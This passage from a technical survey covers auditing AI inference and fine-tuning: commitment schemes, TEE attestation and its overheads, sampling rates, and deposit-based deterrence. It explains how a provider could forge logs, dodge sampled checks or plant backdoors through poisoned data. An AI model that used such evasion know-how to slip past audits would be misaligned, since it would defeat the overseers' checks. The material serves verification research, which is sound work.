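Guo and colleagues advertise IMMACULATE as working without trusted hardware, but their prototype runs the full-precision model inside Intel's TDX, a TEE on the main processor, instead of producing a cryptographic proof. Running the model there takes 400 to 900 times as long as inference on GPUs. The design would also accept a zero-knowledge proof, but the most advanced systems for large models, such as FlashProve, prove the computation of an integer model rather than the floating-point one that IMMACULATE needs.

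Auditors can also use the log to check bills. Reasoning models produce hidden tokens that customers pay for, and a provider could report more of them than the model generated. No test of the visible text can detect this. IMMACULATE's proof covers the token count, so it should expose the overcharging, although Guo and colleagues argue this mathematically and didn't test it.

The design assumes that the provider cheats to save money, does so on at least 10% of requests, and can't recognize the auditor's prompts. The last assumption matters most, because the commitment doesn't help if the provider recognizes a prompt before it replies. Challenges from ordinary customers would make the auditor's prompts harder to recognize.

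A provider might also forge the log. Guo and colleagues argue that forging can't benefit the provider, because producing scores closer to the promised model's would take a better model than the provider's budget allows. They overlook that scoring a finished reply is much cheaper than generating it. A forger would still have trouble, because the logged scores have to lead to the tokens in the reply. Wherever the substitute model chose a token that the promised model wouldn't have, the forger has to falsify the scores, and large changes increase the measured distance from the promised model's scores.

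### Random paths through the computation

An auditor can also recompute a few individual values. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026), the provider builds two Merkle trees. One covers the weights, and the provider publishes its root in advance. The other covers the execution trace (all the activations computed for a request), and the provider sends its root with the reply.

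1. The auditor picks a random value aⱼ in the last layer.
2. The provider opens it, together with all the values aᵢ that feed into it and the weights wᵢⱼ that connect them.
3. The auditor checks that aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ·aᵢ), where φ is the layer's fixed non-linear function.
4. It picks one of the aᵢ at random and repeats the check one layer down, until it reaches the prompt.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking isolated values, but different models compute nearly the same values in their early layers, so many of these checks would miss a substituted model. A path of connected values always passes through the late layers, where models differ most, and links the reply to the actual prompt.

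For Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took 12.4 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one inference on the same computer. The openings are larger than zkLLM's proof (3.4 megabytes versus 183 kilobytes), and weights make up about half of the openings' size.

In return, the auditor gives up certainty. If a provider alters one value in a layer of 4,096, a single path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting it. Checking more paths raises the chance but also the amount of data. Anchuri and colleagues claim that an auditor will notice a different model, but they leave protection against arbitrary forgeries of a language model's output as an open problem.

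The evidence for this is encouraging but limited. One experiment compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. The average difference in the sampled values rose from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. Another experiment tried to forge a trace by gradient descent, adjusting a false input until the right model produced the desired output. In about 3.5 million path checks, the forged values never came close to the real ones. However, a real audit must allow for rounding in step 3, and a difference of 0.013 may leave little room for that.

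The trace is also large. In this test it consisted of 192 arrays of 64 × 4,096 numbers, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per number. The reported speed depends on the trace still being in the GPU's memory when the challenge arrives, so the method suits immediate challenges better than ones that come days later.

Sampling is unnecessary if two providers answer the same request and at least one of them is honest. When their answers differ, they can compare commitments at the midpoint of the computation, then at the midpoint of the half where they first diverge, and repeat this until they find the first step on which they disagree. The auditor has to recompute only that step.

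### TensorCommitments

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Merkle tree with polynomials. The provider fits a polynomial through the state of the model after each block of layers and commits to the polynomial. The auditor then asks for values from some of the layers, checks that each value belongs to the commitment, and recomputes it from its inputs to check that it matches within a tolerance. The auditor favors the layers where tampering changes the output most, but sometimes picks at random so that the provider can't find a layer that is safe to tamper with.

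Inference on LLaMA2-13B took about 10 seconds. The provider's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97% of that time, and the auditor's took 12 milliseconds, or 0.12%. The overhead also stayed below 1% on three newer models. In Baser and colleagues' tests, the auditor detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC.

The auditor must hold the model's weights, about 26 gigabytes for a model with 13 billion 16-bit weights, but it doesn't need a GPU. It also needs public parameters from a trusted setup, in which someone draws secret random numbers, derives the parameters from them and destroys the numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could open a commitment to false values, so the provider must not run the setup.

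### Exact checks and secret weights

| | CommitLLM | IMMACULATE | Random paths | TensorCommitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | matrix products (by Freivalds' check), small steps, choice of token | match between log, reply and token count | openings | openings |
| Approximate | attention; cache only sampled in routine audits | distance from the full-precision model | recomputed values | recomputed values |
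| What the provider keeps | selected internal values | about 1 KB per token | all activations | state after each block |
| For how long | the audit window | a set period | until the challenge | until the challenge |
| Can weights stay secret? | no | yes | no, openings reveal some | no, the auditor holds them |

CommitLLM has the strongest test of a single reply, and IMMACULATE has the best protection for weights. Lim and Yong's system comes closer than either to combining these strengths, by requiring cryptographic proofs for only a sample of the computation. The provider divides the computation into chunks and commits to the values at every boundary. It then proves the first and last chunks, along with a few that the challenge selects.

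On Llama-2-70B, proving 5 of 163 chunks took 21 minutes on a server with 2 terabytes of memory. The auditor checked the proof in 46 seconds without the weights. But only three of the five chunks were chosen at random, so a single false chunk had a 1.9% chance of being among them. The proofs, like Sable's, aren't masked and may leak information about the weights. They also apply to an integer version of the model, and in tests such a version matched the original's top token at only about 85% of positions.

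IMMACULATE is the most practical of these designs for a company that won't reveal its weights, but its only tested version depends on a TEE.

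## The case for relying on trusted hardware

IMMACULATE uses a TEE to recheck a few requests after the provider has served them. The provider could instead run every request inside a TEE. The chip then signs a statement identifying the code it is running, and if that is the promised code, the auditor needs very little evidence about the computation itself. Nobody has to store activations or pick a sample, and altering one reply in a million is as hard as altering all of them. Requests can run at close to normal speed because nobody has to prove or repeat the work. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes such evidence from a TEE as a computationally efficient alternative to zero-knowledge proofs.

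Chip makers call this confidential computing. In a typical setup, a virtual machine inside Intel's TDX controls one or more Nvidia GPUs running in confidential mode. The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory and its traffic with the GPUs, so even the server's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter the work.

### Attestation step by step

1. As the protected machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of code and configuration it loads and chains the hashes together: mₖ = hash(mₖ₋₁, pieceₖ). The final value is the measurement.
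2. The client sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't answer with an old report.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with its private key. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the factory fuses this key into each GPU, and no software can read it. Certificates from the manufacturer show that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
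4. The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with a published value. Nvidia supplies reference values for its own hardware and firmware. For the serving software, the provider publishes the source code and the hash of the finished build. Ideally, anyone can repeat the build and get the same hash.
5. If everything matches, the client encrypts its prompt so that only the attested machine can read it. The owner of the model can likewise withhold the key to the weights until this point.
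6. Public logs keep the signed reports and the code changes, so an auditor can find out later what ran on a given day.

Steps 1 to 5 typically happen once, when the server starts, and add no delay to individual requests. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the evidence is only as strong as the TEE, the manufacturer's attestation service and the published values, which must be up to date.

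### What confidential inference costs

The GPU's arithmetic is almost unaffected. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) multiplied large matrices on a B300, an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, at 99.8% of normal speed. The delays come from moving commands and data between the main processor and the GPU.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that sending the GPU one command takes 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. When they served Qwen3.5-9B with vLLM on one B200, each generation step needed about 185 commands. The expected delay is therefore

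185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds,

and the step did lengthen from 4.5 milliseconds to 6.8, which cut throughput by a third.

Serving programs also copy each new token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for this copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle.

Better software removes most of both delays. The program can record a long sequence of commands once and replay it with a single command, and a separate thread can wait for the copy. Most published figures therefore depend as much on the serving program as on the chip. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that the time between tokens grew by about 1% with a program adapted to confidential mode, but more than doubled with standard vLLM handling one request at a time. *Benchmarking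 Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on the older H100. These gaps are percentages of the lower, confidential rate, so the losses relative to normal service are about 15% and 17%.

| Measured by | Hardware and model | Setting | Throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200, Qwen2.5-72B | adapted SGLang | about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
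| Asad and Grunseid | one B200, Qwen3-8B | standard SGLang | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | adapted SGLang, 2,048-token replies | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | the same | 256-token replies | 14% |
| Nvidia | HGX B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B | adapted SGLang, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1% to 7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, GPT-OSS-120B | light load | 1% |
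| Yin and Wang | B300, four models of 26 to 35 billion weights | standard vLLM, heavy load | 13% to 28% |
| Verma and Drean | eight B300s, Kimi K2.6 | standard vLLM, 1 to 32 requests at once | 30% to 48% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | one H100, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | Google Cloud, fixed request rate | 15% and 17% |

Most of these figures come from companies with a stake in confidential computing, so the low ones deserve some caution, but the same companies also published most of the high ones. An operator who tunes the software will probably lose a few percent of performance on long replies, while one who only switches the mode on may lose a third.

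Swapping models in and out of the GPU is a harder case, because all the weights have to cross the encrypted link. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found that an H100 that kept switching between models had 45% to 70% higher throughput without confidential mode. Software may help here too. Yin and Wang used a loader built for confidential mode to cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4.

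### Why training across many chips costs more

When a model generates text on one GPU, only a few kilobytes per token cross the encrypted link. In the common form of multi-GPU training, each GPU processes different examples, and at every step the GPUs have to combine their gradients so that they all make the same update.

They often do this in a ring. With n GPUs, each splits its gradients into n pieces. The pieces travel around the ring for n − 1 rounds while the GPUs add them up, then for another n − 1 rounds while the totals return to everyone. If the GPUs encrypt their traffic, each one encrypts a piece and decrypts another in every round. With k such exchanges per training step, each GPU performs

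4·k·(n − 1)

cryptographic operations per step. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, counted 142 exchanges per step for GPT-2 XL, which makes 1,704 operations on four GPUs and 3,976 on eight.

In tests by Lee and colleagues, a training step on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges reduced the GPT-2 XL figure to about 3 times. But Nvidia hadn't yet released drivers for this kind of training, so they had to emulate the encryption with their own code. The slowdown has since proved much smaller on real hardware.

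| Measured by | Hardware and model | Training | Throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s, 41 billion weights | 16-bit | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | the same | 8-bit | 19% |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s, mixture of experts, 43 billion weights | tuned | 10% |
| Verma and Drean | eight H200s, Gemma 4 31B | all weights | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | the same | LoRA | 32% |
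| Verma and Drean | eight B300s, Llama 3.3 70B | all weights | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | the same | LoRA | 30% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute their whole loss to the encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean doubt that encryption itself is the main cause. They measured a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on the B300 and nearly the same on the H200, which doesn't encrypt the links between its GPUs. They suspect the delay comes from setup work in Nvidia's firmware. LoRA slows down more because it does less arithmetic per step, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time. On Blackwell systems, the switch that connects the GPUs also lies outside the protected area. The switch normally adds up gradients as they pass through it, but in confidential mode the GPUs have to do this themselves.

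None of these measurements goes beyond eight GPUs in one server, whereas frontier training uses many thousands. Data sent between servers has to go through the main processor at both ends, because a GPU in confidential mode can't exchange data directly with the network card. Asad and Grunseid measured this encrypted path at about 10 gigabytes a second. They didn't measure training over such a connection, but the loss would presumably be larger. Newer hardware may reduce it. Nvidia says that its Vera Rubin system extends confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs, and a standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly within the protected area.

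For now, the losses in the table are in the same range as AFTUNE's overhead for recording a training run, although the models and machines differ. Trusted hardware therefore has a clear speed advantage over cryptographic proofs, but not over recording and replay. Unlike recording and replay, it does not require storing terabytes of activations.

### Services in use

Several companies already sell inference inside TEEs. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviews Phala and NEAR AI, which run models in TEEs, and Venice, which resells access to machines that do. They offer the hardware's certificates as evidence that they keep no customer data. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish the full serving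 software for auditors to inspect.

OpenAI began testing private inference with a small group of customers in November 2026. The feature is an alpha version with no published price, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix).

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that keeps the trusted part small. Most of the serving software, which changes often, runs outside the protected area and handles only encrypted data. A small program, the loader, runs in its own virtual machine, decrypts the data, passes it to the AI chip and encrypts the result. It accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build server has signed. A security chip measures each stage of the loader's startup, and a separate keyserver releases the decryption keys only if the measurement is correct. Anthropic calls this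 early research and doesn't say when customers will get it.

*Beyond Training* (2026) rates attested inference as feasible in the near term and estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. The hardware is ready, but Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock don't yet offer attested inference through their interfaces.

### Private data and the promised computation

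These services mainly promise that nobody else can read the client's data. An audit needs evidence that the stated model produced the reply. Attestation can support both claims, but each needs its own evidence.

Suppose a provider attests a serving program that keeps no logs and loads whatever weights are on the disk. The measurement covers the program but not the weights, so it would stay the same if the provider replaced a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one. The client's prompt would still be private, but the answer would come from the wrong model.

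To rule this out, the attested program has to hash the weights too. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the TEE hashes the weights once at startup and each party's input before the computation begins. It then signs a statement that ties these hashes and the system prompt to the output. *Attestable Audits* (2025) extends this to safety testing. The TEE runs a benchmark on a model and publishes a signed record linking the hashes of the model and the benchmark to the score. When a user later sends a prompt, a new attestation links the reply to the same model and score, so the user knows that the tested model produced it.

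A program that runs the promised model and also saves every prompt would pass an audit of the computation. Cohere's plan to publish its software addresses this risk, since auditors will look for code that logs or leaks data. Anthropic's design is also meant to protect user data and weights. Its loader accepts any program with the right signature, so a client couldn't determine from the loader's measurement alone which model had answered. In its November 2026 announcement of FlashProve, Anthropic still wrote that users can't check which model answered.

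Even a full attestation shows only which code and weights ran. The vLLM fault that broke Kimi K2's tool calls would have passed attestation, because the official weights were running in an unmodified program.

### Where the trust goes

A client who relies on attestation has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware instead of the provider. Song adds that the approach ties an audit to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* also lists network operators and abuse-monitoring systems among the parties that users still have to trust.

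Relying on a TEE also means trusting the software inside it, which is large and changes often. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these private-inference services use, a 2025 review of a shared component called dstack. Otherwise, volunteers read the published code and look for ways the operator could change what runs without changing the attestation. The server also has to be using the TEE, and Miller reports that Phala left one in a developer mode that bypassed it.

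Using several GPUs leaves another gap in verification. Yin and Wang found that a customer renting part of a B300 server can verify the virtual machine and the GPUs, but not the program that configures the switch between the GPUs, so the customer has to trust the server's operator for that.

Physical security may be the most serious problem for an audit. Anthropic's design leaves it to the companies that run the data centers, which makes sense if the aim is to keep outsiders away from customer data. But in an audit, the party under suspicion may own the data center and have unlimited time alone with the chips.

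One reply is to use the TEE only for checking. AFTUNE does this, so no one has to trust the training GPUs, their firmware or the switch between them. The program inside the TEE can also be much simpler. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) makes this argument for a separate checking server. The server's code doesn't have to be fast, so it can stay short, change rarely and run on ordinary processors. If independent teams ran several such servers, a cheat would have to compromise all of them.

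Jin and colleagues still assume that the TEE is sound, and a faulty one could approve a false block. But because the committed records are kept, an auditor can replay the same blocks on another manufacturer's chip if someone later discovers a flaw in the TEE. A provider that ran everything inside the flawed TEE and kept only the certificates would leave an auditor nothing to recheck.

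## How many checks are enough

An auditor who holds a provider's commitments can recheck any part of the recorded work, but rechecking all of it may take as much computation as the work itself, or far more if the check is a proof. Most of the audits described so far therefore check a random sample. The number of checks needed depends mainly on how widespread the cheating is.

### The chance that a sample finds something

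Suppose the work consists of N units, which may be blocks, training steps or replies. The provider cheated on k of them, and the auditor checks s units picked at random. The first check lands on an honest unit with a chance of (N − k)/N. That leaves N − 1 units, of which N − k − 1 are honest, so the second check also misses with a chance of (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The detection probability D is therefore

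D = 1 − (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − s + 1)/(N − s + 1).

Jin and colleagues give an example with 1,000 blocks, 100 of them false, and 10 checks. The chance that all ten checks miss is 900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991, or about 35%, so the audit finds at least one false block about 65% of the time.

A shorter formula is easier to use. If the auditor checks a share p = s/N of the units, each false unit escapes with a chance of 1 − p. Treating these escapes as independent gives

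D ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the example this comes to 63%, which is slightly too low. If one false block is missed, all ten checks must have fallen on the other 999, so each remaining false block is slightly less likely to be missed.

In REPLAYAUDIT, their system for auditing fine-tuning, Xia and colleagues work out the case of 10 checks among 200 training steps. The audit has a 5% chance of checking a deviating step if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. The short formula gives results within a percentage point of these.

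The next table turns the question around and gives the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of detection.

| Units in total | 10% of units deviate | 1% deviate | One unit deviates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 21 | 137 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 205 | 900 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 | 230 | 900,000 |

Sampling can detect widespread cheating with few checks. If a tenth of the work is false, 22 random checks give a 90% chance of catching at least one false unit, whether there are a thousand units or a million. If only one unit is false, the detection probability equals the sampling rate, so an auditor who wants to be 90% sure of finding it has to check 90% of the work.

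These numbers apply when the auditor recognizes every false unit it checks. If it recognizes a false unit with probability d, and a share f of the units is false, the formula becomes D ≈ 1 − (1 − f·d)^s. Guo and colleagues use this formula to plan audits with IMMACULATE, whose test misses most compressed replies. If the test detects one bad reply in a hundred and the provider cheats on a tenth of its replies, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching the provider.

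More checks also mean more false alarms. If the test wrongly flags one honest reply in 100,000, an audit of 3,000 replies would flag an honest provider about 3% of the time.

### Why the sample has to come last

Both formulas assume that the provider chose where to cheat without knowing where the auditor would look. If the provider in the first example had known which ten blocks the auditor would check, it could have computed those ten honestly and faked the other 990 without any risk of being caught.

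In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider proves each layer of a model separately, and an auditor short of time can check only a few layers. But if the provider learns which layers will be checked before it commits to the proofs, it can still tamper with all the others undetected.

Xia and colleagues follow the same order as the inference audits described earlier, in which the provider commits first and a public random number released afterwards picks the sample. They hash that number together with the root of the provider's record, which ties the sample to that one record. (The version they tested uses the auditor's own random numbers instead.)

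Auditing during training is riskier than waiting until the run ends, even if the provider commits to each block before the auditor checks it. Jin and colleagues point out that the checks run on the provider's own machines, so the provider can see how often the auditor checks and perhaps which blocks the auditor prefers. It can then cheat less, or cheat on blocks that seem less likely to be checked. Waiting keeps this information from the provider during the run, but if the run is worthless, the auditor finds out later.

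### Detection rates for a fine-tuning job

Jin and colleagues applied the exact formula to AFTUNE, their system for auditing a grid of layers and steps. They assumed that the provider knows the grid and confines each kind of cheating to as few blocks as possible, and they counted those blocks. The rates below are therefore calculated rather than measured in trial audits. They are for a 128-step job on Llama-3.1-8B, divided into blocks of four layers and eight steps. The finer blocks have half as many layers or, for poisoned data, half as many steps.

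| Deviation | Blocks sampled | Detection | With finer blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skip half of the steps | 5% | 99.3% | |
| Skip a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% | |
| Replace all layers at one step | 20% | 87.3% | 98.0% |
| Change 20% of the parameters at one step | 30% | 51.4% | 76.3% |
| Change 10% of the parameters at one step | 50% | 50.0% | 74.9% |
| Poison 10% of the data | 20% | 35.9% | 59.0% |
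| Poison 10% of the data, auditor checks only input blocks | 10% | 97.8% | 99.9% |

By the formula, skipped steps are easier to detect than changed parameters. If the provider skips half the steps, half of the blocks are false. A 5% sample contains about seven blocks, and the chance that none of them is false is less than 1 in 100. But a change to a tenth of the parameters fits into a single four-layer block at one step. The auditor finds it only if that block is in the sample, so sampling 50% of the blocks gives a 50% chance. With two-layer blocks, the same change affects two blocks, and the chance of sampling at least one rises to about 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

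The gap widens in longer jobs. Three passes over 100,000 examples would produce about 18,750 blocks of this size. Seven random checks would still catch a provider that skipped half the steps. But to have an even chance of finding a single false block, the auditor would have to check more than 9,000 blocks, which would take one TEE about five days.

Poisoned data is easier to find because it enters through the bottom row of the grid, and this job has only 16 blocks there. The 10% in the last row of the table is apparently a share of all blocks, enough to check about 13 of those 16. Even a much smaller sample of the bottom row can catch a large attack. Jin and colleagues cite a published backdoor that used 1,401 poisoned examples. With four-step blocks, those examples would be spread over at least 22 blocks in the bottom row, and checking a tenth of that row would find a poisoned block 90%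 of the time.

But the auditor has to guess the right kind of attack. An auditor who checked only the bottom row would miss a weight changed in the middle of the model.

### Letting training signals steer the sample

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for could still start with whatever seems odd. Proof-of-Learning did this by rerunning the intervals in which the weights changed most. Xia and colleagues developed the idea further in REPLAYAUDIT and measured whether it saves time.

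At every step, the provider reports the loss and the size of the weight update, and seals both with the rest of the record. To score a step, the auditor takes the change in loss since the previous step and the size of the update, measures how far each is from its median over the whole run in units of the typical spread, and adds the two distances. The 15% of steps with the highest scores form a suspicious group. The auditor makes 80% of its checks in this group and the rest on random steps from all those not yet picked. The scores only determine which steps the auditor checks, and a step fails if the replay disagrees with the record, whatever its score.

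Of 10 checks among 200 steps, eight go to the 30 most suspicious steps and two to the others. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model and quadrupled the learning rate at five steps, three of the five were in the suspicious group in each of three runs, which raised the chance of checking at least one altered step from 23% to 64%. When the provider skipped five weight updates instead, only 1 of the 15 skipped updates over three runs was in the group. In the two runs where none were, the chance fell to 5%, because only two of the ten checks were made outside the group.

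They calculated how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of picking a deviating step, with and without steering. They then timed audits of those sizes on a 100-step run of a model with 1.5 billion weights. They used an honest run so that no audit would stop early.

| Deviation | In the suspicious group | Checks without and with steering | Audit time without and with steering | Change in time |
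| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate × 4 at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 and 12 | 265 s and 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 and 6 | 189 s and 63 s | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 and 46 | 265 s and 365 s | +38% |

An auditor could achieve these savings if it knew the attack. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using the positions of the deviating steps, which a real auditor doesn't know. The provider also writes the signals itself, so it can report smooth values for the steps it falsified. In a calculation for the 200-step runs, this pushed all five deviating steps out of the suspicious group, and the auditor needed 92 checks with steering, compared with 74 without it.

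An audit should also catch false reports. In a complete test on the 7-billion-weight model, the provider reported an update of size zero for one step, but the replay gave 0.085. A random audit of ten steps found the mismatch at its eighth check. By then the auditor had spent about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the whole training run.

### Fewer samples, but not always less replay

In the first row of the table, the number of checks falls by 68% but the time falls by only 49%, because checking one step can require rerunning earlier ones. To check step 34, the auditor has to load the last checkpoint, which is at step 30 if the provider saves one every five steps, and rerun everything from there. The auditor also needs the previous step's loss to verify the reported change, so checking step 31 means rerunning steps 26 to 30 as well.

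When Xia and colleagues checked all 100 steps this way, one target at a time, the auditor reran 395 steps, counting repeats. A single pass from start to finish would have needed 100.

Checkpoint spacing affects the auditor's work as much as the number of checks does. For ten checks among 200 steps, Xia and colleagues estimate that the auditor reruns 10 steps if the provider saves a checkpoint after every step, about 28 if it saves one every five steps, and about 86 if it saves one every twenty. These figures count each step only once, even if several checks require it. In the last case, checking 5% of the steps means rerunning about 43% of the training.

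The auditor also tests every step it reruns on the way to its target, so the extra work is useful. With checkpoints every five steps, ten random checks have a 23% chance of directly picking at least one of five skipped updates, but a 55% chance of rerunning at least one. An auditor comparing plans should therefore count the steps it reruns rather than the steps it picks.

### From an overhead budget to a sampling rate

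An auditor can also start from its budget. If a check costs c times as much as producing a reply, and the budget is a share b of the cost of the whole service, the auditor can check a share p = b/c of the replies.

FlashProve's proofs cost 70 to 95 times as much as serving the model, according to Pogorelec. If that ratio, c, is 72 and the provider's budget for proofs is 1% of its serving cost, it can prove 0.01/72 of its replies, or one in 7,200. For a service that produces a million replies of equal length a day, that is about 139 proofs a day.

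- If the provider cheats on 5% of replies, all 139 proofs miss with a chance of 0.95^139, which is less than 0.1%. The auditor catches it on the first day almost surely.
- If it cheats on 0.01% of replies, or 100 a day, the chance of catching it that day is about 1.4%. It takes 166 days to reach 90%, and by then customers have received about 16,600 false replies.
- If it cheats on one reply, the chance is 1 in 7,200.

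If each proof costs 95 times as much as serving, the same budget covers 105 proofs, which would still detect the 5% deviation more than 99% of the time.

All this assumes that each proof covers a whole reply, but a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default. The auditor could use its 139 proofs on single tokens from 139 different replies, but one token is weak evidence. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, a model compressed to 4 bits still produced the right token 92% to 93% of the time. If a proof exposes a compressed reply only about 7.5% of the time, the chance of catching the 5% deviation in one day drops from over 99.9% to roughly 40%. Solberg's system, Sable, covers whole replies, but only for models whose weights are public. Its proofs have about 50 times the serving cost, which would allow 200 a day.

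The assumption that all replies are the same length also matters. A provider saves most by cheating on its longest replies, so cheating on 5% of replies could affect a much larger share of the computation. Selecting replies to check with probability proportional to their length would correct for this.

A check that takes less compute than a proof can be more likely to catch a deviation, even if it is less reliable. An auditor who holds the weights can rerun a finished reply with about 26% of the compute used to produce it, so a 1% compute budget covers more than 38,000 replies a day. If the auditor recognized every false reply it reran, it would have a 98% chance of catching the 0.01% deviation on the first day. If it recognized only one in ten, the chance would still be 32%, compared with 1.4% for proofs.

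False alarms are again the weak point. If the check wrongly flags one in 100,000 honest replies, 38,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm every two or three days, so the auditor would need a more exact check to follow them up.

### How large a penalty has to be

A low detection probability may be enough if getting caught is expensive. Suppose the provider gains G if it gets away with cheating and loses Λ if it doesn't. Cheating has a negative expected payoff when

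(1 − D)·G − D·Λ < 0, or Λ > G·(1 − D)/D.

Xia and colleagues calculate that when an audit checks 10 of 200 steps, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain if one step deviates, 3.38 times if five do, and 1.45 times if ten do.

Under the same condition, rare checks and a small penalty can deter a provider that cheats to save money. Suppose the provider saves half a cent on each reply it serves from a cheaper model, and the auditor checks one reply in 7,200. To deter cheating on one reply, the penalty has to exceed 7,199 times half a cent, or about $36. If the provider cheats on more replies, both its gain and the chance of detection grow, and $36 is still enough at any scale. This works only if the provider, if caught, also has to hand back what it saved. If it can keep the savings, the condition becomes Λ > G/D, and the penalty has to grow with the number of replies it cheats on.

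Su and colleagues derive a fuller condition for OVIG, in which an audit of randomly chosen intervals decides whether the provider gets paid. Let R be the fee, L the deposit the provider loses if it fails, and η the chance that the audit wrongly fails an honest provider. Honest training costs C and the shortcut costs C′. V is whatever else the provider gains from cheating, such as the value of a backdoor. The expected payoffs are

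- honest: (1 − η)·R − C − η·L
- cheating: (1 − D)·(R + V) − C′ − D·L

Honesty pays better when

(D − η)·(R + L) > (C − C′) + (1 − D)·V.

Suppose the fee is $1,000, honest training costs $800, the shortcut costs $400, η is 0.5%, and the provider gains nothing else from cheating. If the chance of detection is 5%, the deposit has to be about $7,900. If it is 41%, no deposit is needed, because the risk of losing the fee is enough to deter cheating. If the shortcut also includes a backdoor worth $100,000 to the provider, the required deposit rises to about $2.1 million at 5% detection and $146,000 at 41%.

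No deposit works if D, the probability that a cheating provider fails the audit, is below η, the probability that an honest one fails. η rises with the number of checks. Before Su and colleagues added a safety margin, their limits rejected up to 0.43% of honest intervals. At that rate, an audit of 25 intervals would fail about one honest job in ten.

### When deterrence is enough

Deterrence should work well against a company that cheats to cut its costs. It saves very little on each reply, so it has to cheat on many, and even a small daily sample is then enough to detect the cheating quickly. A company that is caught can also lose customers as well as its deposit. Jin and colleagues argue that a single detection permanently destroys a provider's reputation. That may be too strong, since customers have forgiven plenty of companies, but losing even one large contract would usually outweigh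 the savings. Anchuri and colleagues likewise recommend their random-path checks for services that answer many queries and face penalties if caught.

This reasoning requires someone who can collect the penalty, which Xia and colleagues assume in their model but haven't tested. An anonymous machine in an open network can lose its reputation and return under another name, so there the deposit alone has to deter cheating.

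Deterrence fails when one act is enough to do lasting harm, such as planting a backdoor or altering the one reply that a client will base a major decision on. If altering that reply is worth $10 million to the provider and the auditor checks one reply in 7,200, the penalty would have to be about $72 billion to deter it. Few companies could pay that, and paying it wouldn't undo the damage. The penalty also may not fall on the person responsible, and an employee who plants a backdoor for a foreign government has little reason to care about the company's deposit.

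Doubling the sample only raises the chance of catching a single deviation from 1 in 7,200 to 1 in 3,600. The auditor has to check everything wherever a single deviation would matter. This is practical for a fine-tuning job as short as the Qwen3-14B one, and Jin and colleagues suggest it for clients who can't accept any risk. A provider serving a million replies a day could use its 139 proofs on the most important replies instead of a random selection. Those replies would be safe, but someone has to know in advance which ones they are.

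## Whether recomputation must match exactly

An auditor who has rerun a sample of the work needs a rule for comparing the results with the record, because even an honest rerun often differs slightly. One approach is to accept any result within a tolerance, which lets the provider train and serve as it always has. The other is to make runs bit-exact, so that the auditor only has to compare two hashes and there is no tolerance to dispute.

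### Where the differences come from

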